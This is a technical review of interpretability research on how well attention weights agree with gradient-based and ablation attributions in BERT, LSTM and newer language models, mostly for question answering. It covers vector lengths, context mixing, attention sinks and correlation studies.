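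They applied this to the smaller BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. On average across heads, the standard deviation of the vectors' lengths was 22% of the mean. In the most variable head, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest. Weight and length also tended to offset each other on some tokens. For the separator token that BERT places after each segment of text, the Spearman (rank) correlation between weight and length was −0.69. For commas and full stops it was −0.25, and for ordinary words it was close to zero. This helps explain the earlier finding that BERT puts heavy weights on the separator even though changing those weights hardly affects its predictions.

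BERT also reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), but rarity had almost no relationship with attention weight (0.06), so the weights alone don't show this effect.

Kobayashi and colleagues then tested whether vector lengths give better rankings, using a German-to-English translation model. They matched each English word to the German word with the largest weight, or with the longest weighted vector, and compared the matches with those made by people. With attention from the step where the English word enters the model, the error rate in the best layer was 29.8% for weights and 25.0% for lengths. With attention from the step where the model produces the word, the best error rates were 47.7% and 41.4%, so the choice of step mattered more than the choice between weights and lengths.

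Plain gradients omit a similar factor, the size of the input. If b = ka, the gradient of b with respect to a is k, however large a is. Gradient times input includes the size of a, which is one reason attention may agree with one gradient method and not another.

Differences in vector length alone would rarely reverse the ranking of two words with attention weights as far apart as 0.7 and 0.3. The lower-weighted word's vector would have to be more than 2.3 times as long as the other word's, and a typical BERT vector is within about 22% of the average length. Lengths may matter even less in newer models. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) found that value vectors in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models had nearly the same length within each head, except for the first token's.

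The value vectors varied much more in direction than in length. In the Llama and Mistral models, the median cosine between the value vectors of two ordinary tokens was about 0.1, which is close to a right angle. In the Gemma models it was about 0.4. Two tokens with equal attention weights and equally long value vectors can therefore push a head's output in almost unrelated directions, and one may raise the answer's score while the other leaves it unchanged. If w is the direction that raises the score, token j contributes αᵢⱼ(w·vⱼ), which is zero when vⱼ is at right angles to w, whatever the length of vⱼ.

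Another weakness of attention weights is that, in long texts, different weights can give the same output. For example, suppose a head's value vectors have one entry each, and three tokens have values of 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 produce an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, although the middle token has the highest weight in the first set and the lowest in the second. The model computes only one of these sets, but later layers would receive the same output from either. This problem arises when a text has more tokens than a value vector has entries. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, and most question answering passages have more tokens than that. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) proposes "effective attention", which removes the part of the weights that doesn't affect the model's predictions.

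### Mixing between positions

The mixing that attention rollout is meant to trace can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that by layer 10 the hidden state at the "Stanford" position comes 60% from the input word "Broncos" and 40% from "Stanford", while the hidden state at the "at" position still comes entirely from "at". If a head puts a weight of 0.7 on the "Stanford" position and 0.3 on the "at" position, it draws 0.42 of its content from "Broncos", 0.30 from "at" and 0.28 from "Stanford". "Stanford" then ranks first by attention weight but last by how much the input word contributes.

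Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, measured how far this goes in BERT, using a gradient method called hidden token attribution that *On Identifiability in Transformers* had introduced. If oⱼ is a head's output at position j and eᵢ is the embedding of input token i, the token's share of that output is

cᵢⱼ = ‖∂oⱼ/∂eᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂oⱼ/∂eₖ‖

The numerator measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the token's embedding, and the denominator makes the shares add up to 1. The same formula works for any earlier set of vectors, so Pascual and colleagues could compare attention with gradients taken at the head's inputs and at the original tokens.

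One study compared attention weights with gradient shares in a BERT model without task-specific training, using 1,800 sentence pairs from a natural language inference dataset. When the gradients were taken with respect to a head's own inputs, their Pearson correlation with attention was above 0.85 in 90% of heads. When they were taken with respect to the original tokens, the correlation fell below 0.5 in most heads after four layers, and the median head was below 0.25 in the last four layers. Attention was therefore a good guide to the positions a head read from, but in later layers it was a poor guide to the words the information came from. Because these gradients explain one head's output rather than an answer, the figures isolate the effect of mixing information across tokens. They don't measure how well attention agrees with an attribution for a question answering model.

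Some heads put most of their attention on the separator or the classification token, and their gradients led back to words throughout the input. Pascual and colleagues conclude that BERT stores general context at the separator and that later heads retrieve it from there. This seems to conflict with Kobayashi and colleagues, who found that the separator contributes very little. But the gradient shares always add up to 1, even when a head's output is tiny, so they can show where a contribution came from but not how large it was.

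Mixing matters less when evidence is identified by sentence rather than by word. *On Identifiability in Transformers* found that BERT's hidden states gather context mostly from nearby words. If so, a head that attends to the wrong word will often still attend to the right sentence.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced Value Zeroing, which measures mixing across a whole layer, including the residual connection and the feed-forward network. To find how much position i draws on token j, the method replaces the value vectors of j with zeros in every head, runs the rest of the layer, and calculates the cosine distance between the original and new hidden states at i. The keys and queries stay the same, so the attention weights do too. Deleting the token instead would change the weights on all the others, and the measured effect would include that change.

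The paper tested the method on grammatical agreement, where it is clear which word should matter. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, the model has to fill in "do", and only the plural "pictures" determines whether "do" or "does" is correct. BERT chose correctly 96% of the time, but in every layer its raw attention weights identified the deciding word less well than random scores did. Using vector lengths improved the result considerably, and Value Zeroing did best. When the paper combined the scores across layers and compared them with the effect of blanking out each word, Value Zeroing had the highest Spearman correlation of the methods tested, but it was still weak at 0.26, or 0.31 after BERT had been trained on the task. The correlations for attention were −0.10 and −0.07.

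In one of the paper's examples, the model had to choose between "were" and "is", and the subject was again "pictures". The prediction depended on that word, since blanking it out made the model's confidence in the correct verb collapse. Value Zeroing ranked "pictures" first, but the attention methods ranked the classification token highest, and the gradient methods ranked "hat" highest, a singular noun elsewhere in the sentence.

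Gradients taken at the middle layers can also mislead. In these tests, they highlighted the deciding word in early layers but not in later ones, even though the hidden state at the blank encoded singular or plural more clearly with depth. The information had probably already moved from "pictures" to the blank, so the original position no longer mattered. Gradients taken at the input embeddings avoid this problem because they include every path through the later layers.

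### Positive weights and a fixed target

The softmax gives every token it covers a positive weight, including tokens that count against the answer. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention on "Jose", from "San Jose State", and 0.4 on "Stanford". At full strength, "Jose" would lower the score of the answer "Stanford University" by 1 and raise that of "San Jose State" by 2. "Stanford" would raise the first score by 2 and lower the second by 0.5. The weighted contributions are then:

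| Token | Attention weight | Effect on "Stanford University" | Effect on "San Jose State" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jose | 0.6 | −0.6 | +1.2 |
| Stanford | 0.4 | +0.8 | −0.2 |

The same column of attention weights applies to both answers, and it ranks "Jose" first. This ranking matches the order of contributions to "San Jose State" but reverses the order for "Stanford University". A gradient attribution can rank the words differently for each answer.

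The measured agreement between attention and embedding-based attributions depends on how a researcher treats negative scores. Keeping the signs ranks "Jose" below a word that has no effect on "Stanford University", while taking absolute values moves it above that word, closer to its rank under attention. Vector lengths and Value Zeroing don't solve this problem because they also measure the size of an effect, not whether it helps the answer.

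Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, give an example from sentiment analysis, where a model judges whether the text "attention based explanations are popular but questionable" is positive or negative. Averaging attention over heads, or taking the highest weight from any head, ranked "popular" first, and none of the other methods did. All the methods gave "questionable" a high score, but only gradient times input and LIME marked its effect as negative. LIME removes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the model's score.

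### Attention sinks

In models that write from left to right, the first token often receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) links this to the rule that tokens cannot attend to later positions. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, while every later token can attend to it. In Llama 3 8B, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys are unusually short but align closely with other tokens' queries, and this alignment is enough to attract the attention. The first token's value vectors are also short.

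The sink can be an ordinary word instead of a special start marker. If a prompt opens directly with the document, the document's first word may become the sink and appear as the strongest evidence for every answer.

Mudarisov and colleagues found that the sink's value vector was typically 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as other value vectors in the same head. For example, a sink with a weight of 0.60 and a relative length of 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, which is less than the 0.10 from an ordinary token with a weight of 0.10. But even after they multiplied each weight by the length of its vector, the sink was still the token that most often ranked first in about half the heads of Gemma 7B and 60% of those in Llama 3.2 1B. In Llama 2 7B, around 70% of heads had no single dominant source.

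They also checked whether the most-attended tokens form a coherent group, meaning that their weighted vectors lie closer to the group's sum than other tokens' vectors do. On a scale where 1 means complete separation, the top 16 tokens in Llama 3.2 1B scored about 0.6 without the attention sink and 0.15 with it. The paper warns against treating the top tokens as a uniform list of relevant words, although its measure is geometric and doesn't test relevance directly.

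Researchers disagree about what sinks do. *BOS Summary* (2026), in a review of work on language and vision models, describes one view that the sink lets a head do nothing and another that it carries global information that shapes the output. Mudarisov and colleagues found that the sink's value vector points slightly away from the others, and interpret this as a small subtraction. For attribution, the dispute matters less when the sink is a fixed start marker in a left-to-right model. The marker's hidden state cannot depend on the text after it, so it holds no evidence from the context, even if the model uses it. BERT's separator, by contrast, can attend to the whole text, so ignoring it could discard information from that text.

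Removing the start marker also leaves the sinks inside the passage in place. Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* that attention in BERT's last layers concentrates on full stops and commas. Ding and colleagues designed their filter for isolated tokens to remove these too.

Sinks can also change the order of the remaining words when a researcher averages several heads. Suppose one head puts 0.95 of its attention on the sink, 0.04 on "Broncos" and 0.01 on "at", while another puts 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 on the same tokens. A simple average gives "Broncos" 0.17 and "at" about 0.31. If the researcher first removes the sink and rescales each head's remaining weights to add up to 1, the averages are about 0.57 for "Broncos" and 0.43 for "at". The order reverses because rescaling gives the first head, which is almost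 inactive, as much influence as the second, and this may not be justified.

### Similarity is not use

Hidden-state similarity measures what two positions have in common, which may differ from what the model used to answer. Suppose the question is where the Broncos practised, and a document says that they practised at Stanford University and later that their team doctor had studied at Stanford. Both mentions of Stanford may have hidden states close to those of the answer, but only the first answers the question. Middle and later layers help separate such mentions, but even there a close match doesn't show that information passed from the mention to the answer.

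The opposite error is also possible. "Broncos" may determine which university the model names without having a hidden state that resembles that of "Stanford University". Attention can link such words through its learned matrices. If h is the hidden state at the answer position and g the one at a context token, the attention score before scaling is hᵀMg, where M combines the query and key matrices. Take h = (1, 0) and

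M = [[0, 1], [0, 0]].

A context token at (1, 0) is identical to h, so its cosine with h is 1, but its attention score is 0. A token at (0, 1) has a cosine of 0 and an attention score of 1. The two methods therefore rank the tokens in opposite orders, even though they use the same hidden states. Whether this happens in a trained model depends on the learned values of M.

Halevi and colleagues compared the two kinds of score inside BERT. For each attention head, they calculated the dot product between every pair of token output vectors. Attention in the last layers went mostly to punctuation, while the highest similarities linked words within the same sentence or repetitions of the same word. In a passage about policing at airports, one head paired "airport" with "airports" and with other occurrences of "airport". Similarity methods easily match repeated words, whether or not the repetition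 matters. The evidence is indirect, however, because they compared the outputs of individual heads on ordinary text, without questions or answers. Dot products also increase with vector length, which cosine similarity ignores.

Some researchers treat similarity as a sign of evidence. In *Finding the Evidence*, Xiao, Han and colleagues (2026) train small models to reason by imitating larger ones. They first find "decision" tokens, where the small model is most uncertain about the next token. They then search for supporting "evidence" tokens, using both the cosine similarity of last-layer hidden states and the degree of disagreement between the two models. They argue that two positions with similar hidden states at this layer lead to similar next-token predictions, so they probably belong to the same reasoning step.

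That argument supports a shared context but not a causal link. Cosine similarity is symmetric, and the method's formula places no restriction on order, so a token written after a decision can count as evidence for that decision even though it can't have influenced it. Training on the selected tokens improved results on most of the mathematics and programming benchmarks, which suggests the selection is useful for training. According to the paper, interventions on individual positions would give its categories a firmer basis.

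### A one-layer model with explicit formulas

Lopardo and colleagues studied a model simple enough that each explanation can be written as a formula. It classifies a text as positive or negative with one attention layer that has several heads. Each head computes attention from the classification token, adds up the weighted value vectors, and multiplies the sum by a final set of weights to get a score. The model averages the heads' scores and classifies the text as positive if the average is above zero.

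For a single head, let αₜ be the attention weight on token t, vₜ its value vector and W the final weights. The head's score is

f = Σₜ αₜWvₜ

An attention explanation reports only αₜ. The gradient with respect to the token's embedding is

αₜWᵥᵀWᵀ + (αₜ/√d) · W(vₜ − Σₛ αₛvₛ) · Wₖᵀq

where Wᵥ and Wₖ are the value and key matrices, q is the query and d is the length of the keys. The first term is the effect of changing what the token contributes at its current weight. The second is the effect of changing the weight itself, which also changes the share left for every other token. Both terms include αₜ, and Lopardo and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the correlation between attention and gradients. Both also include W, which attention ignores.

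Taking the dot product with the embedding gives gradient times input. If cₜ = Wvₜ is what the token would add to the score at full weight, and sₜ is its attention score just before the softmax, the result simplifies to

αₜ[cₜ + sₜ(cₜ − f)]

The example at the start of this section, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and full-strength contributions of 0.1 and 2.0, has a total score of 0.67. Scores of 0.85 and 0 before the softmax produce those weights. Four ways of scoring the two words then give:

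| Score | "at" | "Stanford" |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Weighted contribution | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | −0.27 | 0.60 |
| Fall in the answer's score after deletion | −1.33 | 0.57 |

"At" makes a small positive contribution, but it also reduces the attention on "Stanford". Deleting "at" gives "Stanford" all the attention and raises the answer's score from 0.67 to 2.0. Gradient times input accounts for this effect and gives "at" a negative score. The weighted contribution, like Value Zeroing, treats the attention weights as fixed, and it gives "at" a positive score. In a long text, deleting one lightly weighted word changes the other words' attention weights very little, so the two scores usually differ less.

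LIME's formula is closer to the weighted contribution. It replaces removed words with a placeholder for unknown words. For long documents, Lopardo and colleagues show that a word's LIME score in a one-head model is approximately

1.5 × (αₜWvₜ − α′ₜWv′ₜ)

where the primed terms are the weight and value vector of the placeholder at the same position. A word scores near zero if it contributes about as much as the placeholder would. The proof assumes that no word occurs twice, although the approximation also worked well in tests on film reviews with repeated words.

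Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME offer more insight than attention weights alone. Their formulas support this for the one-layer model, where attention weights leave out the value vectors and the final weights. The formulas don't establish which method is more faithful in a question answering model, and the paper's experiments cover only sentiment analysis.

The formulas don't carry over to deep models. The one-layer model has no residual connections or feed-forward network. Residual connections would be easy to add because they are linear, but feed-forward networks are not, and approximation errors can build up over many layers. A second attention layer also receives hidden states that already mix information from different words, so the gradient with respect to an original word must account for every path by which that word entered those mixtures. The direct link between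 attention weight and gradient applies most naturally to a head and its own inputs, which is where Pascual and colleagues found high correlations in BERT.

Lopardo and colleagues also trained a classifier with six layers and six heads per layer, and compared LIME with the average attention in its first layer. For one negative review, the Pearson correlation was −0.424. Ignoring the signs of the LIME scores raised it to 0.672, so much of the apparent disagreement arose because attention weights cannot be negative. One review is very little evidence. Each position in the first layer also still holds only its own word, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about attention in later layers, where mixing has the greatest effect.

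## How closely do the two rankings correlate across many examples?

Studies that compare attention weights with embedding-gradient attributions over whole datasets mostly find a weak positive correlation. The question answering figures come from recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and were the standard design before the transformer. The best-known transformer figures come from other tasks.

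### Attention and gradients in recurrent networks

Jain and Wallace used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the passage forwards and backwards and produces a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer uses the question as the query to weight these hidden states, and the model chooses its answer from their weighted sum. The questions came from two datasets, CNN and bAbI. Each CNN question is a sentence about a news article with one name missing, and codes such as "@entity13" replace the names. The bAbI questions are about simple artificial stories, and answering them takes one supporting sentence in task 1, two in task 2 and three in task 3.

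They compared the attention weights with two other scores. The first is the absolute value of gradient times input. They blocked the gradient from passing through the attention layer, so this score describes the effect of changing a word while the attention weights stay the same. The second, leave-one-out, deletes each word in turn and measures how much the output probabilities change. The table gives the average Kendall's tau for each question answering task. The last column is for a simpler network, described below.

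| Task | Average length (tokens) | LSTM accuracy | Attention and gradients | Attention and leave-one-out | Attention and gradients, simpler network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 761 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI 1 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI 2 | 67 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| bAbI 3 | 421 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

A tau of 0.20 means that the two methods put about 60% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% for random rankings. On CNN, the correlation with gradients was statistically significant for 99% of the articles, mainly because they contain hundreds of words, enough that even a weak correlation is unlikely to be due to chance. On the very short stories of bAbI 1, only 46% of the correlations were significant, although the average correlation was slightly higher.

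The two rankings correlated less in question answering than in most of the study's other tasks. Average tau values for text classification and natural language inference were between 0.35 and 0.47, except on one dataset of newsgroup posts. This doesn't fit well with a 2019 study by Vashishth and colleagues, described in the review *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022). The 2019 study found attention to be a better explanation, and better correlated with other importance scores, in tasks with two input texts than in tasks with one. But text lengths vary so much between datasets that comparing their tau values is risky.

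The simpler network in the last column has no recurrent layer, so each hidden state depends only on its own word. Agreement was much higher for this network, and Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM's agreement is low because its hidden states mix in information from other words. Part of the difference is built into the comparison, because a word's gradient score in the simpler network includes its attention weight as a factor. But the simpler network's attention also had higher agreement with leave-one-out, by about 0.375 on average across all the datasets, and leave-one-out doesn't hold the attention weights fixed. The simpler network was markedly worse at answering questions.

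Jain and Wallace consider whether the low correlations might come from noise among unimportant words. They argue that such noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, yet those two agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. This answers the objection only partly, because gradients approximate the effect of deleting a word, so the two scores may rank even unimportant words alike. Jain and Wallace accept that attention might still agree strongly with the other measures on the highest-ranked words.

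### Different attention, same answer

In the second half of the paper, Jain and Wallace tested whether a trained model would give the same answer with different attention weights. They kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. In one test, they shuffled the weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In another, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged. For question answering, this meant that half the sum of the absolute changes in the answer probabilities was at most 0.05. For many examples across their datasets, the search found weights whose Jensen-Shannon divergence from the originals was close to the maximum of 0.69. They concluded that a heatmap of the original weights can't show that the model gave its answer because of the highlighted words.

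*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a bAbI example with the story "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden" and the question "Where is Sandra?" The original attention weights focus on "garden" in Sandra's sentence and the alternative weights on "garden" in John's, but the output changes by only 0.003. A person checking the answer would need Sandra's sentence, so the alternative heatmap highlights the wrong evidence. Since both positions contain the answer, it isn't surprising that the model outputs "garden" in either case.

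Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, noticed this pattern in the question answering examples, where the alternative weights move to another occurrence of the right word. They also pointed out that shuffling the weights affected CNN questions much more than the classification tasks. They found the correlation results "convincing" but criticized the alternative weights. A model's attention component is trained together with its other layers, so the model would not have produced weights inserted by hand. The search for alternative weights also handled each example separately, so it doesn't establish that any one model could produce them all. Even if a second explanation exists, the first may still be valid.

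Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to match the original models' predictions while using different attention weights. On four classification datasets, the new weights differed from the originals by an average divergence of more than 0.4, with no real loss of accuracy. The divergence was less extreme than in the example-by-example search. The new weights also seemed to carry less information. When they were used to guide a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours, its F1 score on film reviews was 0.70, compared with 0.91 using the original weights and 0.86 using equal weights. On one of two medical datasets, though, the new weights worked as well as the originals.

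They also found that learned attention hardly helps on some tasks. On a news classification task, a model with equal weights on every word scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention. They wrote that "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped such datasets.

They left question answering to future work, but other evidence suggests that attention does matter there. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* removed hidden states from an LSTM in order of attention weight until its output changed. In question answering, the paper found that the answer changed quickly because the model attends mostly to the answer words. This is compatible with the low tau values, because a few heavily weighted words can determine the answer even if the order of several hundred others has little to do with their gradients.

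### Training a model to agree

*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* also tried to raise the agreement by adding a training penalty for high conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean hidden state. When conicity is high, the hidden states point in nearly the same direction, so their weighted sum does too, whatever the weights are. In an ordinary LSTM, conicity was between 0.43 and 0.56 on the four question answering tasks, compared with 0.04 to 0.19 for vectors pointing in random directions. The penalty brought it down to between 0.05 and 0.10.

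The table shows the accuracy and the average Pearson correlation with attention for question answering, before and after the change.

| Task | Accuracy (%) | Attention and gradients | Attention and Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI 1 | 99.1 → 100.0 | 0.56 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.91 |
| bAbI 2 | 40.1 → 40.2 | 0.16 → 0.70 | 0.05 → 0.75 |
| bAbI 3 | 47.7 → 50.9 | 0.39 → 0.67 | −0.01 → 0.47 |
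| CNN | 63.1 → 58.2 | 0.58 → 0.75 | 0.45 → 0.66 |

Across all the paper's tasks, the correlation with gradients rose by a reported average of 64.84% in relative terms. More than half of that figure comes from two datasets where the correlation started near zero, bAbI 2 (which rose from 0.16 to 0.70, a 338% increase) and a set of paired questions from Quora. The median rise is about 31%, and on natural language inference the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

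The correlation improved greatly on every question answering task, but accuracy on CNN fell by about five percentage points. On bAbI 2, the model still got about 60% of the answers wrong, so the agreement between its attention and gradients mostly describes how it reaches wrong answers.

The ordinary LSTM's Pearson correlation of 0.58 on CNN is also much higher than the tau of 0.20 that Jain and Wallace found. The two networks were not identical, but the choice of measure probably explains much of the gap. Pearson correlation depends most on the few words with large scores, while tau counts every pair of words equally. In long articles, attention and gradients may therefore agree moderately well on which words score highest and hardly at all on how the rest rank.

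These results show that agreement depends on the model as well as on the two methods. Other changes to training can lower it. Bibal and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Meister and colleagues in which models trained to concentrate their attention on fewer words generally showed less agreement between attention and other methods, though people often assume such attention is easier to interpret. A match between attention and gradients in a retrained model is also no reason to trust the original model's attention weights.

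### Agreement in a transformer

Neely and colleagues extended the comparison to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using attention rollout from the classification token. They compared rollout with Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME, Grad-SHAP, and Deep-SHAP. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients and Deep-SHAP on DeepLIFT. Both approximate Shapley values, which use a rule from game theory to divide a result among the inputs that produced it. For each dataset, the researchers trained three copies of the model from different random starting points and explained 500 predictions from each copy.

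None of the five datasets involves question answering. SST-2 and IMDb are sentiment datasets, MNLI and SNLI are natural language inference datasets, and the Quora dataset is for deciding whether two questions are duplicates. Bibal and colleagues list question answering among the tasks in this study, presumably because of the Quora data, but that task doesn't give the model a context or require it to find an answer.

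| Dataset | Rollout and Integrated Gradients | Rollout and DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| SST-2 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| MNLI | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| SNLI | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Quora | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

Attention rollout agreed weakly with both DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, but those two methods agreed no better with each other. On all five datasets, DeepLIFT was closer to rollout than to Integrated Gradients. Taking DeepLIFT as the standard would therefore have given more reason to reject Integrated Gradients than attention rollout.

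Even closely related methods reached at most moderate agreement. Tau was 0.39 to 0.55 between Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, and 0.45 to 0.60 between DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP. It was only 0.04 to 0.18 between Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which are supposed to approximate the same quantity. A tau of 0.2 between rollout and a gradient method therefore looks less poor when compared with these figures than with the maximum of 1.

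The correlations also varied widely from one example to the next. For rollout and Integrated Gradients on SST-2, the mean was 0.05 and the standard deviation was 0.17. If the values are roughly normally distributed, the two rankings were negatively correlated in more than a third of the sentences.

Attention flow, the slower alternative to rollout, did not agree noticeably better with Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT. Its tau with these methods ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 on four datasets, and it could not run on the IMDb reviews because they were too long.

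Agreement also did not obviously depend on how much the model relied on learned attention weights. With equal weights instead of learned ones, DistilBERT's accuracy was 18 percentage points lower on MNLI but only about one point lower on IMDb, yet Rollout and DeepLIFT agreed almost equally well on the two datasets.

In a bidirectional LSTM, by contrast, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agreed strongly on the two sentiment datasets, with tau values of 0.73 and 0.87, while the tau values between attention and either method ranged from 0.11 to 0.25. On the tasks with two input texts, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT agreed less, with values from 0.25 to 0.50. So the pattern Jain and Wallace relied on, in which other methods agree with each other but not with attention, appears in some recurrent models but not in this transformer.

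### Must a valid explanation agree with other methods?

Jain and Wallace assumed that faithful attention weights would correlate with other measures of importance, but they added that those measures are not "ground truth" and that how strong the correlation should be is subjective. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not dispute the assumption, and later researchers used higher agreement as evidence that they had made attention more faithful. Neely and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating agreement as evidence of faithfulness, because the other methods don't agree among themselves, similar explanations can have uncorrelated rankings, and there may be no single ideal explanation to match.

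The argument that the other methods disagree with each other is strong for DistilBERT. Chaszczewicz points out that a test of agreement only works if one of the methods is already close to ideal. If Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT produce nearly unrelated rankings, attention can't match both. The argument is weaker for the LSTM on sentiment, where the gradient methods do agree, though this may only be because both compare the input with the same baseline.

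Neely and colleagues use a sentence from SST-2 to show that similar explanations can have uncorrelated rankings. The average tau across all the methods was 0.01, but the heatmaps look much alike, and every method except Integrated Gradients highlights the word "technically". Tau can be low even when two methods agree on the top words. If they rank the same word first in a 20-word sentence and order the other 19 at random, 19 of the 190 pairs include the top word and are concordant. The rest cancel out on average, so tau is about 0.10. If the methods also agree on the second and third words, tau is still only about 0.28.

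The top words influence tau even less in longer texts. Perfect agreement on the top ten words of an average-length CNN article would add less than 0.03 to tau, so the value of 0.20 is almost no help in judging whether attention and gradients identify the same evidence.

The SST-2 example is hand-picked, and the similarity is a visual impression, but the paper's other example strengthens the case. For a pair of MNLI sentences, "But there are many more who still need our help" and "10,000 people still need our help", the methods highlight visibly different words. Yet the average tau was 0.05, slightly higher than for the heatmaps that look alike. At values this low, tau doesn't separate explanations that a reader would call similar from those they would call different.

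The methods may still disagree about the important words. Neely and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Krishna and colleagues that found widespread disagreement between attribution methods even when it compared only the top-ranked features. A low tau value may therefore occur when the methods agree on the most important words as well as when they don't, and only a measure restricted to the top words or sentences can distinguish the two cases.

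The most general of the three objections is that there is no single ideal explanation. Sarpong and Commey make it more precise by listing what two methods must share for a disagreement between them to be informative. Both methods must explain the same output at the same level of detail, and use the same baseline, the same path from baseline to input and the same way of altering the input. An attention weight has no baseline or path, and it doesn't explain a particular output score. By this standard, a low correlation between attention and Integrated Gradients is to be expected and isn't evidence against either method.

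The argument against agreement as a test has less force for leave-one-out, a simple form of ablation that measures how the output changes when a word is removed. If attention weights are supposed to show which words the answer depends on, their failure to predict this change counts against them, whether or not they agree with other attribution methods. The average tau between attention and leave-one-out was between 0.11 and 0.31 on the question answering tasks. Unimportant words cause the same problem here, and deleting one word can miss evidence that the passage repeats, but these values are still better evidence about faithfulness than a comparison with a gradient method.

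Instead of relying on agreement, Neely and colleagues suggest trying several methods and asking people whether the explanations match their intuition for the task, possibly alongside other diagnostic tests. On its own, asking people tests plausibility, not faithfulness. Neely and colleagues therefore argue against using agreement, which is a poor test of faithfulness, but don't offer a better one.

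When correlations are low, a full ranking of words by attention can't substitute for a ranking by gradients, or the reverse. Swapping one for the other will change much of the order, whichever is closer to the truth.

### Large language models

The recent study most similar to these found much stronger agreement, but not for question answering. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) compared attention with gradients in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on 85 ordinary documents. Their attention score averages the attention a token receives over all heads and all positions in the text, weighted by the length of the vector each head passes on. Their gradient score measures how strongly the model's outputs at all positions respond to small changes in the token's embedding.

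The average Spearman correlation was 0.635 with the weighting by vector length and 0.534 without it. For normally distributed scores, these would correspond to tau values of about 0.45 and 0.37, well above the figures for DistilBERT. Maiorca and colleagues first removed the general effect of position, so the correlation isn't just due to both scores favouring the same parts of a text. When they compared attention scores from one document with gradient scores from another, the correlation was 0.02.

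This agreement concerns a token's influence on the text as a whole, but an attribution for question answering has to explain one answer. A score averaged over every position would be nearly the same for a question about the Broncos as for one about the Panthers. Averaging over hundreds of positions may also hide disagreements that matter for a single answer.

The study's other results suggest that much of the shared pattern comes from the text. One model's attention scores had an average correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of 66 others on the same document. Gradient scores from models without attention matched the transformers' attention about as well as a transformer's gradient scores did. If models with different designs produce similar rankings, the agreement may reflect which words help predict ordinary text and need not extend to the evidence a model uses for a specific answer.

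Other recent work leaves the same gap. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) trained language models to give explanations that match their own attributions. Improvements measured with LIME mostly did not carry over to Integrated Gradients, or vice versa, which fits the earlier finding that attribution methods disagree. The commonsense questions in its data come without a passage to search, and the comparison doesn't include attention. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) compares attention rollout with Integrated Gradients, but for sentiment classification.

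None of these 2025 and 2026 studies correlates attention with embedding gradients for answers drawn from a context. The CNN and bAbI figures from 2019 appear to have no equivalent for large language models.

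## What do the two methods show in BERT models trained to answer questions?

BERT answers a question by marking a span of the passage, so almost any attribution is likely to give that span a high score. Finding the words that led the model to choose that span over another is a harder test. Few studies of BERT-style models compare attention with embedding-based methods directly. Captum compares them on a single sentence. Two other studies cover many more questions, but neither tests BERT's own attention weights. Most other work examines only one method.

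### One example in detail

The second part of Captum's tutorial reuses the question "What is important to us?" and the one-sentence text that answers it. In BERT's last layer, the attention weights are highest on the separator token and along the diagonal, where each token attends to itself. When Captum combines the 12 heads of each layer, the same pattern appears, and the classification token also stands out.

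Integrated Gradients gives very different results. In the first part of the tutorial, Captum reports that the question words "what" and "important" get most of the attribution for the start of the answer, and that "kinds", the answer's last word, gets a high score for the end. The model uses the same attention weights to predict both ends of the answer, so they cannot reflect this difference. The gradient scores also depend on the choice of embeddings. These results are for BERT's full input embeddings, whereas "it" ranks first for the start when the scores cover only the word embeddings.

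Captum then uses gradients to score each attention weight by its effect on the start or end of the answer. The diagonal and the separator no longer stand out. For the start, four of the last layer's 12 heads link "what" with "it", and another links "important" with "to", the first word of the answer. For the end, one head links "humans" with "kinds". Captum describes these scores as more meaningful than both the raw weights and vector lengths of the kind that Kobayashi and colleagues proposed.

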